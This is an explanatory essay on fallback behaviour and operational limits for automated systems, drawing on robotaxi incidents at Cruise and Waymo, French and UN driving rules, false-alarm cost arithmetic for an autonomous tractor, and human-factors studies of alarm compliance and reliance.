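A remote helper can often resolve the problem without travelling to the vehicle. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the vehicle information or advice and the vehicle does the driving, from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes in real time. Remote assistance tolerates a poor connection better, because a remote driver has to react to live video. If that video is half a second late, a car moving at 30 km/h is already about 4 m ahead of where the driver sees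 it.

### The car that pulled over with a woman underneath

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it.

The car stopped, then moved off again towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

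The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical causes, reported in January 2024 that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car then pulled out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor side impact and was what its designers had intended for that case. A side camera had a view of the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. Exponent found that the car made its final stop only after it detected abnormal wheel movement. The firm judged that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

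California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

If the car had stayed put, it would not have dragged the woman, although moving to a safer place is usually considered the more advanced fallback and probably is after most collisions. The choice depended on a diagnosis the car made just after the collision, using sensors that the collision might have affected.

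A designer can allow for the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose that moving with a person under the car is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a city lane for a few minutes. The car should then stay where it is if the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. On a fast road at night, where a stationary car is a serious danger, moving might be only ten times as bad as staying, which raises the threshold to about 9%. These ratios are invented, but if the real ratio for a city street is close to the first, a car that has just hit something it can't identify there should stay still until someone has looked underneath.

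### When hundreds of cars ask at once

Stopping until a person has checked the situation works well for one car. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city.

Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car would ask a remote worker to confirm this and wait for the answer. In a blog post a few days after the outage, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but that the outage had caused a spike in requests. The backlog delayed some answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes the cars halting in the middle of city streets, and the company paused its service.

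The problem was capacity. Suppose a fleet makes 300 requests for help in a ten-hour day, and each takes a helper 30 seconds. With one request every two minutes, a single helper would be busy only a quarter of the time. If all 300 requests come within a few minutes, ten helpers working without a break can answer 20 a minute, and the last car waits 15 minutes. Blocked streets then make it harder for other cars to get through, which may lead to more requests.

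Averages from ordinary days are a poor guide to staffing because a blackout affects every car in the district at once. Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, so Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation checks. It announced an update that would give the cars information about outages in the area, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It described the checks as a precaution from its early deployment that no longer suited the size of its fleet.

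The update deals with dark traffic lights, but not with other conditions that could stop many vehicles at once. Semafor also reports that in April 2026 at least a hundred driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city. A contractor who supervises tractors on 20 farms has the same problem on a smaller scale, since one band of rain could stop them all in ten minutes, but the tractors can wait in their fields while he deals with them one by one.

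### No dry place to stop

On 18 November 2026, San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly the city's average for all of November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before it suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. Some cars were already in trouble by then, and at least five came to a standstill in flooded streets, according to the mayor.

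One of the cars, carrying a passenger named Amy Gutiérrez, stopped at a flooded junction. Company staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely into the right-hand lane. The car that blocked traffic beside the Panhandle stood in the lane with the least water, which was probably the best place for it but was also the best lane for other traffic. A third rider's car idled in the road and told its occupant to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Staying inside is sensible beside fast traffic, but not if the water is rising.

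Stopping in place is safe only if the place stays safe, and in a flood it may not. Pulling over can be worse, because water collects at the kerb. During the Atlanta storm of May 2026, a Waymo tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) recounts the experience of the passenger, the newspaper's videographer Rachael Knudsen. A remote agent had to reverse the car out. The car got stuck twice more on the same journey, the last time under a bridge, where it chose the lane with more water. The app estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes, though another driver collected her in about 20. The journey took two and a half hours instead of 20 minutes.

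The car park would have been a good place to stop on a dry day. A prepared list of safe stopping places therefore needs to state the conditions under which each one is safe, and the car has to check those conditions before heading there. The tractor's stopping place, the level ground at the foot of the slope, has the same problem if rainwater drains there.

Sometimes the only good fallback is to suspend service before conditions leave the domain. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo did this in the Bay Area ahead of the next storms, citing the need to keep routes clear for emergency crews. A car already in its depot doesn't have to find a dry place to stop. But passengers lose the service for longer, even on streets that never flood.

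### What the law requires

French law requires an automated driving system to warn the driver before it leaves its operational design domain, where possible. *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a methodological paper from the transport ministry's infrastructure and mobility directorate (DGITM), quotes article L319-3 of the highway code, which requires the system to ask the driver to take over in three situations: when its state no longer lets it control the vehicle, when its conditions of use no longer hold, and when it predicts that they probably won't hold for the rest of the manoeuvre. A system that could detect fog ahead but waited until it was in the fog to ask would break the last part of the rule.

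DGITM also recommends that every attribute in an ODD be observable by the system or its supporting equipment. It argues that sudden hazards, such as a particular kind of road user, should not be used to define the ODD. If meeting one counted as leaving the ODD, the driver would have to expect the car to hand back control each time, and no driver could learn all the hazards involved. Under the French definition, a highly automated car must handle any traffic hazard or failure within its domain without asking for help.

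Regulation 157 contains a similar duty. The system may operate only while the weather and the road allow it, and if they stop allowing it, the system must issue a transition demand immediately. Before the car gets approval, the manufacturer must declare the kinds of situation that trigger a demand and demonstrate the system's response.

A broader United Nations regulation will cover fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports its adoption on 24 June 2026, but that vote did not bring it into force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft, numbered 185. It becomes law for the countries concerned unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* counts 62 parties, so 13 objections would stop it. An official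 told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027.

In a separate vote the same day, 13 countries, including the United States and China, added identical rules to another agreement. Before the vote, the law firm Sidley Austin described a draft of those rules in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. The draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, weather and lighting, and to argue from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It set no numerical performance requirements, so a fixed ten-second wait seems unlikely. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the drafters changed the fallback requirements again before the final version.

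China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that it applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. The standard requires the system to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition if the person who should take over fails to do so.

These duties clearly require the system to detect the exit, but it is less clear who is responsible when it doesn't. DGITM states that its paper doesn't divide responsibility between the system and the driver. A French order of April 2021 does so for criminal law. While the system is driving in accordance with its conditions of use, the driver isn't liable for how the car moves, and the manufacturer can be liable for deaths and injuries if it was at fault. The driver becomes liable again when he takes over, or when he ignores a request to take over and the time allowed runs out.

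That scheme fits badly when a system fails to notice that it has left its conditions of use and keeps driving without asking anyone to take over. Blaming a driver who was never asked would be hard to defend, and the system's duty to ask suggests that the manufacturer is liable. But the manufacturer could argue that it is liable only for driving within the conditions of use, and the text gives that argument some support.

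Investigators may also have little evidence. Regulation 157 requires the car to record its exchanges with the driver, so an investigator can tell whether a takeover demand came before a crash and how the driver responded. If the system didn't detect that it had left its domain, the record contains no demand. It shows that the system was driving, but the investigator has to find out from another source how thick the fog was.

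## False stops and the price of narrow limits

If a tractor stops at every sign of trouble, its operator has to go out to the field each time. Salah Issa, who directs the University of Illinois's agricultural safety programme, told AgUpdate that an operator has to find out why a tractor stopped before letting it carry on, which could get annoying if it keeps stopping for no apparent reason. "If he has to keep going back, he doesn't save time," Issa said. He thinks an operator might eventually consider turning off the safety sensors.

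A false stop is a stop, or a call for help, when the machine could safely have continued. It can come from a sensor error, such as a dust reading that is too high, or from a limit that is tighter than the machine needs, and the farmer has to make the same trip in both cases. When the limit is too tight, the monitor correctly reports a domain exit, but the conditions would have done no harm.

If Issa is right, a machine that stops too often may be no more usable unattended than one that never stops. But he was describing what might happen, not what farmers have done. A University of Illinois review of more than 60 papers on the safety of automated farm machines found that most were about sensing obstacles, with limited work on risk assessment or ergonomics. There is therefore little evidence from farms, and most of the support for Issa's claim has to come from arithmetic, laboratory experiments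 and other industries.

### Six false stops a day

The tractor's tool blocks once in 50 hours on average, or once in 3,000 minutes. Suppose its monitor makes one decision a minute, catches 95% of blockages, and errs in 1% of trouble-free minutes. That sounds like a good monitor. But in 3,000 minutes it raises about 30 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones. In general,

share of alarms that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

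where *d* is the share of blockages caught, *p* the chance that a blockage begins in a given minute, and *f* the share of trouble-free minutes with a false alarm. Here about 3% of alarms are real, and the farmer gets six false stops in a ten-hour day.

If each false stop requires a 100-dollar visit, false stops cost him 60 dollars an hour, twice the 30 dollars of labour he saves by leaving. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces false stops to 0.6 a day and their cost to 6 dollars an hour. About 24% of alarms are then real.

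The makers could reach a false-stop rate of 0.1% with a better sensor, or keep the current sensor and require stronger evidence before stopping. The second method is cheaper but misses more blockages. If the monitor's readings follow normal distributions with the same spread in good and bad minutes, the stricter rule cuts the catch rate from 95% to about 81%. The table adds the cost of the blockages, using the earlier figures of $100 for each one the tractor catches and $5,000 for each one it misses.

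| Monitor | Blockages caught | False stops in ten hours | Cost of blockages (dollars an hour) | Cost of false stops (dollars an hour) | Gain from leaving (dollars an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 6 | 6.90 | 60 | −36.90 |
| Same sensor, stronger evidence required | 81% | 0.6 | 20.50 | 6 | 3.50 |
| Better sensor | 95% | 0.6 | 6.90 | 6 | 17.10 |

Changing the rule alone barely makes unattended work worthwhile, and no other setting of the same sensor does much better. Most of the gain has to come from a sensor that better distinguishes blockages from ordinary work.

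These figures also limit the objection. A farmer who leaves a tractor with no detection loses 70 dollars an hour, so if he has to be elsewhere, the original monitor is still better than no monitor unless it causes more than about nine false stops a day. If he can stay in the cab, he is better off doing so once there are more than about 2.3 a day.

The cost of a visit matters as much as the number of visits. With six false stops a day, leaving would pay only if each visit cost less than about 38 dollars. That is possible if the farmer is working in the next field, but not if he lives two hours away.

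At night he may sleep through the call. If he does, the tractor with the original monitor would work an average of only 100 minutes of a ten-hour night before a false alarm stopped it until morning. With the lower error rate, it would average about seven and a half hours and get through 55% of nights without a false stop.

### Compliance and reliance

After a month of false stops, the farmer might begin restarting the tractor from his phone without looking at it. He might also stop believing that a night without stops means a clean field. These would be losses of what Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on a warning when it comes. Reliance, which Meyer uses more narrowly than Lee and See, is not taking precautions while there is no warning. In Meyer's example of a cockpit light that warns of carburettor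 ice, a pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on, and relies by not checking for ice while the light is off.

Operators would be right to rely a good deal on the original monitor. Over a ten-hour night, it has about a 1% chance of missing a blockage, while an unmonitored tractor has an 18% chance of blocking at least once.

Checking the tractor after each stop is also worthwhile, though only just. Restarting it without looking carries about a 3% chance of a 5,000-dollar loss, or roughly 150 dollars on average, while a visit costs 100. So the farmer should go out every time, even though he will find nothing wrong on 32 visits out of 33. Few people would keep that up. Even if he did, leaving the tractor to run alone would cost him more than staying in the cab, so staying is the more sensible choice.

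### Misses and false alarms in the laboratory

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms or misses do more harm. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and press a key when its value left a safe range. A synthetic voice announced these failures to three of the four groups. The voice was always right for one group, prone to false alarms for another and prone to misses for the third. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a failure.

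The researchers told the students whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which errors to expect. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials.

| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms in trials without a failure | Average response time (seconds) | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 1.91 | 2.04 |
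| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.88 | 2.61 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse on the gauge task than students with no aid. They also took 1.69 seconds to respond to real alarms, probably because they checked the gauge first. Students with the perfect aid took 0.41 seconds and those with the miss-prone aid took 0.37, so misses did not reduce compliance with alarms.

False alarms also seem to have reduced reliance. Students in the false-alarm group tracked the target poorly even before any alarm sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge. They could have ignored it until an alarm sounded, because their aid never missed a failure. Their tracking error was higher than the miss-prone group's, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the finding that false alarms do more harm depends mainly on the gauge results.

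Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms make people lose faith in the whole system because they are easy to notice. A student could recognise a false alarm at once but might not learn of a miss until the trial ended. The difference is larger on the farm, because a false stop requires an immediate trip to the machine, while a missed blockage stays hidden until somebody looks at the ground.

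In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by making the two errors equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones with an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. Trust fell by a similar amount with either error. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms, as Meyer's distinction predicts. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) had 88 participants perform a simulated flight task. They also found that false alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance.

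So false alarms are not always worse for trust, and part of the extra harm in the 2006 experiment may have come from how obvious the false alarms were. Their effect on compliance is more consistent, but not universal. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports an experiment in which participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

The consequences of each error probably matter too. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that a false alarm on a train might only cause needless braking and a delay, so people may consider misses worse. A farmer whose tractor could run someone over might tolerate more false stops than one worried only about badly tilled soil.

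In the laboratory, about 56% of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid were real, compared with 3% of the tractor's, and students could check an alarm by glancing at a gauge.

An overall accuracy figure can hide the problem. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 12 experiments in *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and estimated that an automated aid improves performance if it is right more than 65% of the time. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 72%, and they found no reliable link between performance and either the false-alarm rate or the share of alarms that were real. The tractor's original monitor isn't worth having for a farmer who could stay, even though it is right in 99% of minutes, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.97%.

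Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool's accuracy was above the range they had estimated when they counted many cases in which it had correctly given no alert, and below that range when they counted none. Controllers generally thought the tool gave too many false or nuisance alerts.

### Photographs that the software would not grade

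Diabetes can damage the retina, and early screening can save a patient's sight. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a Google system to look for this damage in photographs of the eye. The researchers report that before the clinics adopted the system, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist.

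The system did not grade photographs it classified as too poor, reportedly about a fifth. This limit is sensible in principle, because a guess from a blurred image could send someone home with untreated disease. But poor lighting in the clinics led to ungradable photographs and frustrated the system's users, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. Connection problems delayed screening or forced clinics to reschedule appointments. There were also concerns about the time, money and travel these problems might require of patients.

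Some of the rejections were presumably correct, because nobody could have graded those photographs. Others would be false stops if a nurse or doctor could have read the image easily. A patient who has to make another journey bears the same burden in both cases.

A rejection rate per photograph also understates the share of patients affected, because each patient has two eyes. If the system rejected 20% of photographs independently and nobody retook them, 36% of patients would have at least one eye without a result. The real figure would be lower if rejections tended to occur in both eyes of the same patient, or if retakes often worked.

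*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger Thai trial that ran from December 2018 to March 2020. The trial kept the limit on image quality and referred patients whose photographs were ungradable. Of the 7,651 patients analyzed, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for eye disease, an ungradable photograph or poor eyesight. The combined figure doesn't show how many were referred because of the photograph alone. For disease that threatened sight, the system was 94.7% accurate.

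In that trial, retina specialists also read every image as a safeguard, so the system wasn't working unattended. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the results, says the trial left questions open, including whether the system would reduce human graders' work as hoped.

### From puddles to floodwater

Some Waymo cars slowed for floodwater but did not necessarily stop. SFist, a San Francisco news site, suggests that this behaviour was "likely an over-compensation" for earlier cars that had stopped completely in traffic over small puddles. Its evidence for the puddle stops is a video on Reddit, and the connection between the two behaviours is conjecture.

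The conjecture is plausible because shallow and deep water produce similar readings if a car can't judge depth well. If engineers require stronger evidence before the car stops, it will avoid many stops for puddles but also fail to stop for some floods. Better depth measurement could reduce both errors. A car that turned round or took another street wouldn't have to choose between blocking traffic and driving into the water.

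### Widening the limits

When false stops come from an unnecessarily tight limit, the makers can widen it. Suppose the tractor's ODD excludes soil above a certain moisture level because wet soil clogs the tool. If the farmer suspects that the tractor could work in slightly wetter ground, he can ride along to find out.

To be 95% confident that blockages there happen no more than once every 50 hours on average, he needs 150 hours without one, assuming they occur at random. If they happened once every 50 hours on average, the chance of seeing none in 150 hours would be e⁻³, or about 5%. If one blockage occurs, he needs about 237 hours in total.

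At 30 dollars an hour, 150 hours of watching costs 4,500 dollars, as much as 45 needless visits. One farmer may not think that worthwhile. Thirty farmers with the same tractor and similar soil could each watch for five hours, and the maker could then widen the limit for all of them. A limit that protects people needs far more evidence, because nobody would accept a serious injury every 50 hours.

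Widening a limit in this way preserves its purpose. If the makers widen it only because customers complain, they may just exchange false stops for missed blockages, which customers will complain about later.

### Doing less than stopping

A tractor could respond to some alarms by slowing down, or by raising the tool and checking again, before it calls someone and waits for them to come. Fraunhofer IESE argues that makers often set limits for worst cases that rarely occur, which restricts the machine the rest of the time. It recommends adjusting the safety settings during operation, for example with a model that estimates how likely a nearby pedestrian is to be at risk.

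Such adjustments still serve the purpose of the limits if each setting, such as half speed in thicker dust, has its own tested limits.

Checking alarms remotely can also save many visits. Suppose the farmer gets a picture with each alarm, needs ten minutes to deal with it, and can clear 80% of false stops from his phone. At 30 dollars an hour, those ten minutes cost 5 dollars, and one false stop in five still needs a visit. The average false stop then costs 25 dollars instead of 100. Even with six false stops a day, leaving the tractor unattended now saves him about 8 dollars an hour.

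But this depends on him really looking. If he mistakenly dismisses more than about 9% of the real alarms, the extra ruined ground cancels the saving. He seems likely to make that mistake after 32 false alarms for every real one, and low compliance would do the most harm when the alarm is real.

Airports already use a graded response of this kind. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* that modern explosives detectors for cabin baggage catch 75% to 90% of targets and give false alarms on 6% to 20% of harmless bags. Sending every flagged bag for a second search slows the checkpoint, so some countries first let a screener judge the alarm from the X-ray image.

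Huegli and colleagues tested how this affects professional screeners' search for other weapons, and included 99 screeners in the analysis. A simulated detector marked areas that might contain explosives. In some bags, it marked a harmless area while a gun or knife lay elsewhere. Screeners missed more knives when the detector misled them in this way. The researchers recommend considering a rule that sends flagged bags straight to the second search, or giving screeners clearer instructions.

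A farmer who checks only the forward camera after a dust alarm could miss a blocked tool in the same way, so every stop message should include a view of the tool.

### Changing the field instead of the tractor

Operators can also keep the limits as they are and change the place where the machine works, so that conditions meet the limits more often. A farmer can cut back a branch that keeps triggering the obstacle sensor or repair the fence that lets cattle in. A clinic can improve the lighting in the room where nurses photograph eyes.

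If the farmer picks stones until blockages come half as often, he loses less to blockages, but a smaller share of the alarms are real. With the better sensor, that share drops from about 24% to 14%, because the false stops continue at the same rate. He may think the monitor has got worse, although it hasn't. Removing whatever causes the false stops makes each alarm more believable.

### Switching the monitor off

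Issa compares a tractor's safety sensors with the switch that stops a mower's engine when the rider leaves the seat. People sometimes disconnect that switch to keep the mower running. A farmer would be strongly tempted to disconnect the tractor's original monitor too, because doing so would immediately end six needless visits a day. An early run without blockages could then mislead the farmer again, since there would be a 37% chance of having none in the next 50 working hours.

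But if he still leaves the tractor alone, his average costs rise from about $67 an hour to $100. The ODD would list the same limits, but nothing on the machine would enforce them.

Switching off the blockage monitor is harmless only if someone watches for blockages instead. A maker could let the farmer disable the monitor while he is in the cab, so that he can work through a bad patch without interruptions, and have it come back on when he gets out. But mower owners have learned to bypass seat switches, and a farmer with six false stops a day would have a good reason to do the same.
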